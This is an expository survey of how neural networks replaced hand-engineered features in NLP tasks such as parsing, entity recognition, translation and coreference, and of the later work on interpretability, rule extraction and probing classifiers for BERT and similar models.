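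Chen and Manning removed the hand-written combinations of features. Their network takes 48 items as input (18 words, the tags of those words and 12 labels of links already made), each represented by an embedding of 50 numbers. Each hidden unit cubes a weighted sum of the inputs, g(z) = z³. This produces terms such as x₁x₂x₃, so the unit can respond to three inputs together without a template for that combination. The network was 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate with the cube than with the other functions they tried. In one of the 200 hidden units, the largest weights belonged to the top word on the stack, its tag, the tag of its leftmost dependent and the label of the link between them. The standard templates did not contain that combination.

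The system still relied on a good deal of hand-made knowledge. Chen and Manning followed an earlier feature-based parser when they chose which positions to include, and their English tags came from the log-linear tagger of Toutanova and colleagues. The tags added about 1.7 points in English and nearly 10 in Chinese, where the parser received tags assigned by human annotators rather than by a program.

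On one version of the English test data, the new neural network parser linked 92.0% of words correctly and processed 1,013 sentences per second. MSTParser was equally accurate but processed 12 sentences per second. MaltParser linked 90.1% of words correctly and processed 535 sentences per second.

Later parsers needed fewer chosen positions. *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016) describes a parser that linked 93.6% of English words correctly with only four features and pretrained embeddings. A bidirectional LSTM reads a sentence word by word in both directions, carrying information forward, so the numbers for each word already reflect the words around it.

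### Named entities without name lists

Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, used the same kind of network to recognise entities without name lists, spelling features or part-of-speech tags. Their recogniser combines an embedding of each word, learned from unlabelled newspaper text, with a representation from a small LSTM that reads the word's letters forwards and backwards. Because an LSTM tends to retain its latest inputs best, the forward reading mainly represents the end of the word, and the backward reading mainly represents the beginning. Ratnaparkhi's templates for prefixes and suffixes served the same purpose.

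A larger LSTM then processes the whole sentence, and a conditional random field predicts the sequence of labels. The system still uses the annotated corpora and the label scheme, along with a little preprocessing that replaces every digit in the English text with a zero.

The system scored an F1 of 90.94 on the English test data, against 88.31 for Chieu and Ng's log-linear recogniser, which used name lists. Removing the pretrained embeddings lowered F1 by 7.31 points, so unlabelled text was again by far the most important substitute for hand-written features. Letter-level input added only 0.74 points in English but 8.60 in Dutch (from 73.14 to 81.74).

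In German and Spanish, the new recogniser by Lample and colleagues beat all the earlier systems in their comparison. In English it did not, because a system by Luo and colleagues had reached 91.2 the year before. The comparison therefore does not fully support Lample and colleagues' conclusion that they had the best results ever reported in standard evaluations. Luo's system used spelling features, part-of-speech tags, word clusters and knowledge bases, and it also learned to link names to the things they refer to. The German and Spanish results matter more for the argument about features, because researchers had found that building new name lists and rules for each language took a lot of work.

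### Translation as a single network

Translation systems had more parts to replace. A phrase-based system translated short sequences of words with a table extracted from existing translations. It used separate models to score word order and fluency, and a log-linear model to combine all the scores.

In 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le built a translation system from two LSTMs. One encoded the source sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other produced the translation from that list alone. This design removed the phrase table and the separate models used in phrase-based translation. It still required pairs of translated sentences, a vocabulary fixed in advance and a search through possible outputs. An ensemble of these networks scored slightly higher than a phrase-based baseline on English-to-French translation.

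A list of fixed length represents long sentences poorly. Attention removed this limit, and the network of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio translated long sentences much better. It performed about as well as a phrase-based system on sentences with no words outside its vocabulary. An overall score did not show which constructions it translated better, so researchers later wrote more specific tests to find out.

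### Coreference without a parser

Coreference resolution groups the phrases in a text that refer to the same thing, such as "a fire in a Bangladeshi garment factory" and "the blaze". Until 2017, even neural systems for this task relied on a parser and on hand-written rules that proposed candidate phrases, called mentions. If the rules missed a mention, the system could not link it. The rules in one leading system missed more than 9% of the labelled mentions in its training data.

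Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, removed both the parser and the rules. Their network considers every sequence of up to ten words as a possible mention. For a sequence i and an earlier sequence j, it adds up three scores:

s(i, j) = s_m(i) + s_m(j) + s_a(i, j)

The first two scores indicate how likely each sequence is to be a mention, and the third indicates how well j fits as something i refers back to. Leaving i unlinked scores 0, so the network links i to an earlier sequence only if their total score is positive. A document of 454 words, the average in the training data, has about 103,000 possible sequences, of which at most about 4,500 have ten words or fewer. The network keeps about 181 with the highest mention scores and compares only those.

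Earlier systems also used the parser to find the head of each phrase, such as "fire" in the example. Lee and colleagues instead used attention to weight the words in a sequence, and trained the attention only on the coreference task. The word with the largest weight was the grammatical head in 68% to 93% of cases, depending on the length of the phrase.

The network still uses some hand-written features. Its input includes whether two phrases have the same speaker, the genre of the text, the length of each phrase and the distance between phrases, with distances sorted into ranges such as 5–7 and 8–15. Removing length and distance lowered F1 on the development data by 3.8 points, more than removing either of the two sets of pretrained embeddings did. A system known for doing without engineered features therefore still depended heavily on a few simple ones.

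On the test data, the network reached an average F1 of 67.2, against 65.7 for the best earlier system, and an ensemble of five networks reached 68.8. Lee and colleagues could still replace the output of one step with the correct answer, as researchers had done with pipelines, because the network scores mentions separately. When they used the annotators' mentions, F1 on the development data rose from 67.7 to 85.2. Part of this gain is unrealistic because the annotators marked only phrases that corefer with another phrase, so using their list reveals that every mention has a partner.

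The embeddings also introduced a new kind of mistake. The network linked "the flight attendants" to "the pilots'", probably because "attendants" and "pilots" have similar embeddings. Similar words often refer to the same thing, but here they referred to different groups.

### BERT and the end of separate designs

By 2017, neural networks had replaced most hand-written features in these tasks, but researchers still designed a different network for each one. BERT, which Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, made much of that design work unnecessary.

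BERT is a Transformer that produces one hidden representation for each word or word piece in a text. During pretraining, it learns to predict the roughly 15% of pieces that are masked, using the context on both sides. It also predicts whether one passage followed another in the original text. To adapt BERT to tagging or entity recognition, researchers add one output layer and fine-tune the whole network.

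Collobert and colleagues had also pretrained a network on unlabelled text, but they transferred only its word embeddings. They had to train all the layers above the embeddings on the much smaller annotated corpora. In BERT, nearly all the layers are pretrained, so a word's representation already depends on its context before training for the task begins. For example, "Washington" can have different representations in "Washington said" and "in Washington".

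Models for more complicated tasks kept some task-specific structure. *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution Revisited* (2021) simplified the system of Lee and colleagues, which other researchers had extended in accurate but complex ways. With a pretrained Transformer, the simpler version was again a competitive baseline. Because BERT was widely used, it also gave researchers who wanted to analyse networks a common model to study.

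### Where linguistic features still helped

Some researchers still thought hand-written features were useful, and there was enough support for putting linguistic knowledge into networks to hold a workshop on it. *Using Linguistic Features to Improve the Generalization Capability of Neural Coreference Resolvers* (2017) argued that such features help when a system is used on text unlike its training data. Lee and colleagues' benchmark gains do not refute this, because their training and test documents came from the same collection. Some of the proposed features also required the head of each mention, which Lee and colleagues' network did not take from a parser.

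Name lists also remained useful. *Improving Neural Named Entity Recognition with Gazetteers* (2020) added them to neural recognisers and showed that the method could also be applied to a network with a deep pretrained encoder. The lists may help because they can contain names that are rare or absent in the training text.

The replacement was also slower in some languages. *Neural Approaches for Data Driven Dependency Parsing in Sanskrit* (2020) reported that the best parsers for Hebrew and Turkish still used hand-crafted features. Words in these languages take many forms and carry much of the grammatical information themselves. However, one of the two studies the paper cites for this was already old, dating from 2015.

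*Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* claims that networks clearly extract better features than people write, but the three studies it cites date from 2015 and 2016. In one of them, by Lample and colleagues, a system with many hand-written features still had the highest English score. The evidence supports the narrower claim that networks could match or beat feature-based systems on standard benchmarks without most of the old features. It does not show that adding features to a network no longer helped.

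By 2025 and 2026 the dispute seems to have become less urgent, because the old tasks had lost prominence to large language models. A developer who gets answers directly from a language model may have no separate tagger or parser to add features to. The experiments from 2017 and 2020 are too old to show whether a name list would still improve a current system on specialised text.

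## Why the neural replacements were regarded as opaque

In 2018 Belinkov and Glass wrote that many people thought neural models opaque compared with the feature-based systems they had replaced. Their argument for analysing networks centres on that comparison. The usual reasons for understanding a machine-learning system, such as trust, fairness and safety, also apply to language programs. Language researchers had another reason, because they were used to systems that took parts of speech, word classes and syntactic relations as input. Much of the new research was therefore about how a network captures these concepts when nobody supplies them.

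End-to-end networks removed three things that had made the older systems at least partly readable: names for the properties the model used, a single weight for the effect of each property, and intermediate results, such as a parse tree, that a person could check. A system could lose only one of these. Chen and Manning's parser still took part-of-speech tags as input and built its tree in readable steps, but the tags passed through 200 hidden units, so no single weight measured a tag's effect.

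### Properties without a unit of their own

Neural taggers still take readable words as input, but they no longer describe those words with named features. Ratnaparkhi's tagger had a feature for the ending "-ing", whereas Collobert and colleagues' network turned every word into 50 unnamed numbers. One of those numbers might happen to track a familiar property, such as whether a noun is plural, but a network can also store a property exactly in a combination of several numbers.

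Suppose a network has to keep track of the number of the subject and the tense of the verb. Let s be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let t be +1 for the past and −1 for the present. Two hidden units hold these values:

h₁ = (s + t) / √2

h₂ = (s − t) / √2

| Clause | s | t | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dogs barked | +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| the dogs bark | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
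| the dog barked | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| the dog barks | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

A researcher who watched only the first unit would see the value 0 for both "the dogs bark" and "the dog barked", which differ in number and tense. Neither unit alone represents "plural" or "past", but the two together preserve both features, because (h₁ + h₂) / √2 equals the number feature s and (h₁ − h₂) / √2 equals the tense feature t. Number is a direction in the hidden representation, at 45 degrees to the axes of both units.

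The next layer can use this direction easily, since it starts by taking weighted sums. To recover the number of the subject, it can give both units a weight of 1/√2. Another network could store s and t in separate units, with different weights in the next layer, and produce the same output for every clause, so the training data would give no reason to prefer the more readable network, just as they gave no reason to prefer one way of dividing a weight between two features that always occur together. Because a layer applies the function g to each unit separately, some arrangements can be more useful to the network than others, but these need not match a linguist's categories.

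Real embeddings show something similar. Belinkov and Glass describe work by Artetxe and colleagues, who applied a linear transformation to learned embeddings and uncovered linguistic information that was not apparent before. The right transformation is easy to find in the two-unit example because s and t are known. Finding it in a real network requires text that people have already labelled for number, which is what probes use.

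### Effects that depend on the other inputs

In the log-linear model that labelled "Washington", the word "said" added the same amount to the total in every sentence. With a hidden layer, a word's effect can depend on the other words in the sentence. In semantic role labelling, for example, a phrase to the left of the verb is less likely to be the doer if the verb is passive, because the doer usually moves to a phrase with "by" after the verb.

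Let x₁ be 1 if the phrase is to the left of the verb and x₂ be 1 if the sentence is passive. The output y should be 1, for "doer", when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used a version of it as his first test, because a network without a hidden layer cannot learn it. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

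h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Moving the phrase to the left of the verb raises y from 0 to 1 in an active sentence and lowers it from 1 to 0 in a passive one. These effects average to zero, which would wrongly suggest that position is irrelevant. Multiplying the weights along each of the two routes from x₁ to y and adding the results is also misleading. It gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is correct for passive sentences but has the wrong sign for active ones.

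With a hidden layer, the researcher does not have to write a combined feature for this case, but the model then lacks the weight that the feature would have had.

This small network is still easy to understand because it has only four possible inputs to try. Collobert and colleagues' tagger looks at five words from a dictionary of about 100,000, which allows about 10²⁵ windows. A researcher can delete a word and run the tagger again, but the change in the output shows only that word's effect in that window.

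### Translation without a reliable alignment

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared neural systems with phrase-based ones. They also briefly named, but did not test, a seventh challenge, which was that neural systems were much less interpretable. They wrote that the reasons why the training data led to particular word choices were "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

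Phrase-based translation systems relied on word alignments, which record the source words that each translated word corresponds to. Neural systems lacked this readable intermediate result, but attention seemed to provide a replacement. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio displayed their network's attention weights as a grid, with darker and lighter squares linking English words to French ones, and the grid looked much like an alignment.

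Koehn and Knowles ran a conventional alignment program, fast-align, on source sentences and their neural translations. They then checked how often the source word with the most attention was the one that the program had aligned with the output word, and how much of the total attention fell on aligned words:

| Translation | Most attention on the aligned word | Share of attention on aligned words |
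|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In one German sentence, all the attention weights appeared to be off by one position, although the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for this. They considered the German-to-English system an outlier, but had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. In the other five systems, about a quarter of the output words did not match the alignments produced by the program fast-align, though some of the mismatches could be fast-align's mistakes.

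Attention also does more than align words. To translate a verb, a network may also need information about the verb's subject and object. The hidden representation at each source position contains information from the whole sentence, so attention to a word's position is not necessarily attention to that word. Researchers could make the weights more like alignments by training the network on the output of a conventional alignment program, but this meant adding alignment information that the phrase-based system already had.

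Failures were also harder to notice in neural translations. Koehn and Knowles tested systems on a German film subtitle that means "Look around you". The phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong even to a reader who knows no German. The neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", a fluent sentence with no visible sign of error.

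### Which kind of transparency was lost

"Opaque" can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably reaches a unique solution.

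All three losses described above reduced decomposability. The names belonged to the inputs, the weights were parameters, and separate calculations produced the parse trees and alignments. Koehn and Knowles's complaint is also partly about algorithmic transparency, because they asked how the training data had led to a choice of words.

Lipton considered it uncontroversial that linear models have an advantage over deep networks in algorithmic transparency. The advantage is real, but when features overlap, the solution is unique only with a penalty like the one Toutanova and colleagues used.

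The older systems have the weakest claim to simulatability. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough features, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also notes that a person cannot mentally work through a very large number of rules, even if each is simple. Toutanova and colleagues' tagger is far too large to work through this way, while the network with two hidden units is small enough.

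However, Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, and the feature-based taggers needed much less of that work. For a common word, Ratnaparkhi's templates activate fewer than ten features per possible tag. With 45 tags, a person would look up and add fewer than 450 weights, which would take less than eight minutes at one per second. Collobert and colleagues' tagger multiplies 275 inputs by 300 sets of weights, then the 300 results by another 45 sets, for a total of 96,000 multiplications. At one per second, labelling one word would take almost 27 hours, and the person would not know what most of the intermediate numbers meant.

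Lipton argues that networks can be more decomposable than linear models, because they usually work on raw or lightly processed input, which people understand, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform comparably. This argument is only partly convincing for language. A word is easier to understand than the path NP↑S↓VP↓VBD, but the path has a definition that a linguist can check against the sentence, and the numbers in an embedding do not. Whether a network's input is readable therefore depends on whether one counts the words or the embeddings as the input.

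*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. On that view, a large log-linear tagger can be decomposable and algorithmically transparent without being simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by Lipton's three senses and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but it calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

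### Whether opacity mattered

Belinkov and Glass acknowledged the objection that performance matters more than explanation, and Lipton also took it seriously. He warned that demanding transparency could rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks, and that the demand might sometimes reflect only an institution's bias against new methods. For example, a hospital that insisted on a model its doctors could understand might get worse predictions for its patients.

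Relying on performance is a problem because a test score covers only what the test measures. Lipton gives an example from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The prediction was right for the hospital's records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, it would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same records would not have revealed the problem.

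The translation results show that a good score on one kind of text can be misleading about performance on another. Koehn and Knowles used BLEU, which measures the overlap between a system's output and a human translation. On computer manuals, the neural system trained on such manuals scored 42.1 and the phrase-based one scored 39.8. On legal text, the same neural system scored 1.9 and the phrase-based one scored 3.7. Koehn and Knowles discovered this by testing the systems on other kinds of text, without looking inside them, so better tests could provide some of what people wanted from transparency.

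Another objection is that a network is far more accessible than most things scientists study. A researcher with a copy can record every value, change any of them and repeat the same input as often as necessary, which nobody can do with a human translator. The network's opacity therefore does not come from missing data. Lipton noted that people have none of his three forms of transparency, and that they may explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it.

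Belinkov and Glass describe an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a network's hidden values to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then adjusted the values when the prediction was wrong. This improved the network's agreement predictions, and the effect lasted through the rest of the sentence. The researchers did not report whether the change damaged the network's predictions in general. But the experiment shows that researchers can study the hidden values of an "opaque" network, even though the values are hard to interpret.

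### Analyses from before the replacement

Researchers had been working on this difficulty for decades. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland presented a network that learned to turn a verb's root into its past tense. They wanted to show that a system could behave as if it followed a rule without containing a statement of the rule. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed" or "camed", and eventually "came" again.

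Before describing the full model, Rumelhart and McClelland analysed a version with eight input units and eight output units, small enough that they could print all 64 connection weights. They trained it on an artificial "rule of 78". Each input activated one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output repeated the first two units and swapped 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 became 2-4-8.

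The rule is visible in the weights. Each of units 1 to 6 had a weight of about +60 to its own counterpart in the output and about −37 to the other two in its group. Units 7 and 8 each had a weight of about −50 to their own counterpart and about +50 to the other's. A reader can add up three weights for any output unit to check whether it will be active.

They then made 1-4-7 an exception, which the network had to leave unchanged. The network first saw only the exception and one regular pattern, and after 20 rounds it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. After ten further rounds with all 18 patterns, it wrongly applied the rule to the exception, much like a child who says "comed". After 500 rounds it was nearly always right. Units 1 and 4 had acquired strong positive weights to output 7 and strong negative ones to output 8, and other weights had changed so that similar patterns,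 such as 1-5-7, still followed the rule.

Even here, where every weight was visible, the network did not store the exception in a separate place. Rumelhart and McClelland observed that the weights needed for one association depended on which others the network had learned. They could read the weight matrix because the network was small, had no hidden layer and used units whose meanings they had assigned. The input units of the full model were also defined in terms of the sounds in a verb. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) returned to the past tense with modern networks that had to learn their own representations of sounds, without such predefined features. It argued that the new networks' design and performance answered many of the criticisms that linguists had made of the 1986 model.

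In 1990 Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word. He encoded each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the input contained no information about which words were nouns or which had similar meanings.

After training, he froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden representation at each of the 27,354 words. He averaged the representations for each distinct word and used a clustering program to group similar averages. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups. The verbs divided further by whether they took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with smaller groups for people, large animals, food and breakable things.

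According to a footnote in the paper, the averaging could account for part of the similarity between words of the same class, because the hidden representation depends strongly on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words. The clusters are therefore weaker evidence of what the network had learned than they appear to be.

By 1991, some researchers had concluded that a representation spread over many units was impossible to analyse. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, disagreed and listed several techniques already in use, but admitted that their results had been limited. Clustering could show that a network represented "window" as a noun, but it had not shown whether the network distinguished the word's use as the subject of "The window broke" from its use as the object of "The boy broke the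 window".

Elman trained a network on sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", in which "feed" has to agree with "boys" and not with the nearer "Mary". He analysed its hidden representations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Elman concluded that the representations encoded grammatical relations and clause structure.

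This technique searches for combinations of units, as the two-unit example requires, and needs no labels. But it would fail on that example if the four kinds of clause were equally common. Number and tense would then vary by the same amount, so every direction would have the same variance and the method could not distinguish the two that represent number and tense.

McClelland and his co-authors trained Elman's type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. When the network had the minimum number of hidden units, its hidden patterns came to correspond to the states of the grammar. But the network could also recognise the strings perfectly without that correspondence, so correct behaviour does not guarantee that a familiar description of the task will fit what happens inside the network.

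### Extracting rules from networks

Other researchers tried to replace a trained network with rules that people could read. *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed these methods and warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain their results. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* described networks as apparent "black boxes", and Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* noted that they had often drawn criticism for being hard to understand.

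Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, combined rules about the subject with a neural network and, after training, extracted rules that experts could understand. The program in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* relied more on querying the network. It submitted inputs, recorded the outputs and built a decision tree to reproduce them. Applied to the small network for semantic roles, such a method could try all four inputs and return the rule "doer if left of the verb or passive, but not both".

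Researchers judged extracted rules by their accuracy, consistency, comprehensibility and fidelity, meaning how closely the rules reproduced the network's answers. Suppose a network chooses between two labels and is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the rules agree with it in 95. The rules could be right in anywhere from 85 to 95 cases. Rules that corrected the network's mistakes would explain it less well than rules that repeated them.

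Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) noted in *Truth will come to light* that most rule-extraction methods so far had been for feedforward networks, which do not carry information from one step to the next as Elman's did. Rules stated in terms of a network's inputs are also hard to understand unless those inputs mean something to a person. After researchers replaced named features with embeddings, a program could still extract a rule such as "if the 17th number for the previous word is above 0.3, choose adverb", but a linguist would learn almost nothing from it, even if it reproduced the network's choice every time.

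## Looking for linguistic properties inside a network

To test whether end-to-end networks had learned the old linguistic categories, researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic property from a network's hidden representations. According to Belinkov and Glass, this was the most common way in 2018 to connect parts of a network with linguistic properties, although different groups called it "auxiliary prediction tasks", "diagnostic classifiers" or "probing tasks".

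### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a translation network distinguishes nouns from verbs, although it was not trained on part-of-speech tags. The researcher freezes the network's parameters so that training the probe cannot change them, runs the network on a hand-tagged corpus, and records each word's hidden representation with its correct tag. The probe is trained on these pairs to predict the tag from the representation. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences and compares it with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common tag.

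The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden representation h by a table of weights W and adds a constant for each label, a formula that Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write as:

logits = Wh + b

The logits are scores, one per label, which the probe turns into probabilities. A linear probe thus has the same form as the last layer of a neural tagger. Because it can combine the values of several units, it could recover the subject's grammatical number in the earlier two-unit example, where neither unit alone represented it.

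Probing gave the old annotated corpora a new use. Part-of-speech tags and parse trees, which pipelines had passed as inputs to later programs, became the answers that a probe has to predict.

### Early results from translation and sentence encoders

In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight asked, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, whether a translation network learns the syntax of the source language as a by-product of learning to translate. As Belinkov and Glass describe the experiment, Shi and his co-authors trained one network to translate English into French and another into German. They ran both encoders on an annotated corpus and used logistic regression, a linear probe, to predict syntactic properties of words and whole sentences.

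The encoders learned a significant amount of syntax at both levels. The lower layer preserved local properties better, while the upper layer tended to hold more global and abstract information. Because the networks received only strings of words, they must have learned this syntax from training on translation, not from a parser. Their knowledge of syntax was incomplete, and the study also examined which kinds they had failed to learn.

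In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested for much simpler properties. They compared two ways of turning a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. One averaged the embeddings of the sentence's words. The other used an LSTM autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a sentence and a decoder network tries to reproduce it. Using 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they trained probes to predict which of eight length ranges a sentence belonged to, whether it contained a given word, and which of two of its words came first.

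With enough dimensions, the LSTM's representations let the probe identify a sentence's length range with 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the most common range. With 1,000 dimensions, the probe also got the order of two words right in 91% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

More surprisingly, the probe reached 70% on the order task when given the averages, even though an average contains no record of word order. Adi and colleagues suggested that this was because some words tend to come before others in English. A probe that receives "the" and "dog" can often predict their order without any information about the sentence, so 50% was too low a baseline for deciding whether a representation encodes order.

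The averages also allowed the probe to predict sentence length with 45% to 65% accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers replaced every word with a random one, so the probe was not relying mainly on words typical of long or short sentences. The information about length is mostly a side effect of averaging. Embeddings point in many directions and partly cancel out, so the average gets closer to zero as more words go into it. If the embeddings were independent with a mean of zero, the typical size of an average of n words would be proportional to 1/√n, and a 20-word sentence would typically have an average half as large as a 5-word one.

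Adi and colleagues also found that a network can improve at its task without its representation becoming more informative. When they increased the LSTM's representation from 750 to 1,000 numbers, the decoder reconstructed sentences better, but the probe became worse at identifying which words a sentence contained. They suspected that the larger decoder had become good enough at predicting English to rely less on the encoder.

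### Whether BERT contains a pipeline

The best-known probing result suggested that a network had learned to divide its work the way older NLP systems did. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) froze the 24-layer version of BERT and trained probes for eight tasks, including tagging, two forms of parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference.

Each probe received only the representations of the words it had to label. For example, to find the role of "a special edition" in the earlier newspaper sentence, it would receive the representations of that phrase and of "issued", and the correct label would be Arg1. Any information it had about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

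Tenney and colleagues located each task in the network in two ways. For one, they gave the probe a weighted average of all the layers and let it learn the weights s_ℓ. The sum Σ ℓ · s_ℓ is then the average layer that the probe relied on. For the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in F1 from each new layer, Δ_ℓ. The average layer at which the gains occurred is:

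expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose F1 is 70 with the word embeddings alone and rises to 80, 84 and 85 as the probe gets the first three layers one at a time. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4.

Both measures put the tasks in the same order: parts of speech, phrases, syntactic links between words, semantic roles, and coreference. The 12-layer BERT showed roughly the same order at the same relative depths.

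However, the two measures differed on where in the network this happened. The largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to the many examples that can be guessed from shallow statistics. Some tasks had no clear location. For semantic relations, the weights were close to uniform across the layers. The abstract places named entities between parsing and semantic roles, but in the detailed results the probe solved many entity examples in layer 1 and others much later.

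Individual sentences often did not follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once the probes had identified it as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to organisation, the correct label, since Toronto here is a sports team. A pipeline that recognised entities before assigning roles could not have corrected the first label.

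Later work weakened the comparison with a pipeline. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) showed that the order of tasks can change with the amount of context the test examples require. Coreference often links words that are far apart, while a part-of-speech tag may depend only on the word itself or its neighbours. In Tenney and colleagues' data, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before BERT had used any context. A task can therefore appear in later layers because its examples need more context, rather than because the network performs it after the others.

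*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) found the evidence for such a separation by layers inconclusive. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of 337 papers on syntax in Transformers, draws partly on that work for its view that representations change gradually and in overlapping stages. In the review, 56 studies reported where in the network probes for syntax worked best, most often the middle layers. These studies usually described syntactic information as stronger in those layers, but not confined to them. The evidence still supports an average tendency from local to more abstract properties through the layers, but there is little support for distinct modules like the programs in a pipeline.

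### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. A large enough probe could use the hidden representation only to recognise each word, then memorise the word's usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For part-of-speech tagging, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "dog" might always have tag 17 and "cat" tag 4. Knowledge of grammar is useless for predicting such tags, and the probe can only memorise them. The measure they proposed, selectivity, is the difference between the two scores:

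selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a linear probe scores 96% on real tags and 70% on random ones, and a larger probe scores 97% and 92%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 26 points and the larger one only 5. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network because the probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones.

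Researchers have also run probes on networks with random parameters. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that probes already reach high accuracy on these untrained encoders. The encoders have learned nothing about language, but their hidden representations still depend on the input words, and a probe can often infer the linguistic property from them.

Both checks favour small probes, but they can miss information. Belinkov and Glass report that the few studies comparing classifiers found deeper ones more accurate overall, with little change in which network or layer scored highest. The gains were largest for properties that need more detailed linguistic knowledge, such as the depth of a parse tree.

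Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the right type of probe from first principles. They proved that, under certain conditions, the last hidden representations of two networks with identical outputs differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a shift. Since the choice between such representations is arbitrary, they argue that it should not affect what a type of probe can find. If the type must also have a fixed, limited capacity, only polynomials up to some degree meet both requirements, with linear probes being the degree 1 case.

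A degree-2 probe can also multiply pairs of hidden numbers, so it could recover the earlier "exclusive or" rule for semantic roles. If x₁ stands for position and x₂ for voice, the rule is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which no linear probe can compute from x₁ and x₂ alone.

Lee and Kondor tested one type of degree-2 probe on grammatical agreement between words in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The probe's AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than that of linear probes. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. If a linear probe fails to find a property, that is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. The theorem applies to the last layer, but most probing studies focus at least as much on the layers below.

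Zhang and McCoy approached the problem by building probes instead of training them. They assumed that a network represents a sentence as a sum of fillers and roles, with each word multiplied by a vector for its grammatical position:

h ≈ W · vec( Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for a role such as subject, ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and vec writes the result as a single list. W and b belong to this approximation, not to the probe. Without the roles, the sum of the word vectors would be the same for "the chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef". If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the word in any role, so the formula predicts that linear probes should work and what their weights should be.

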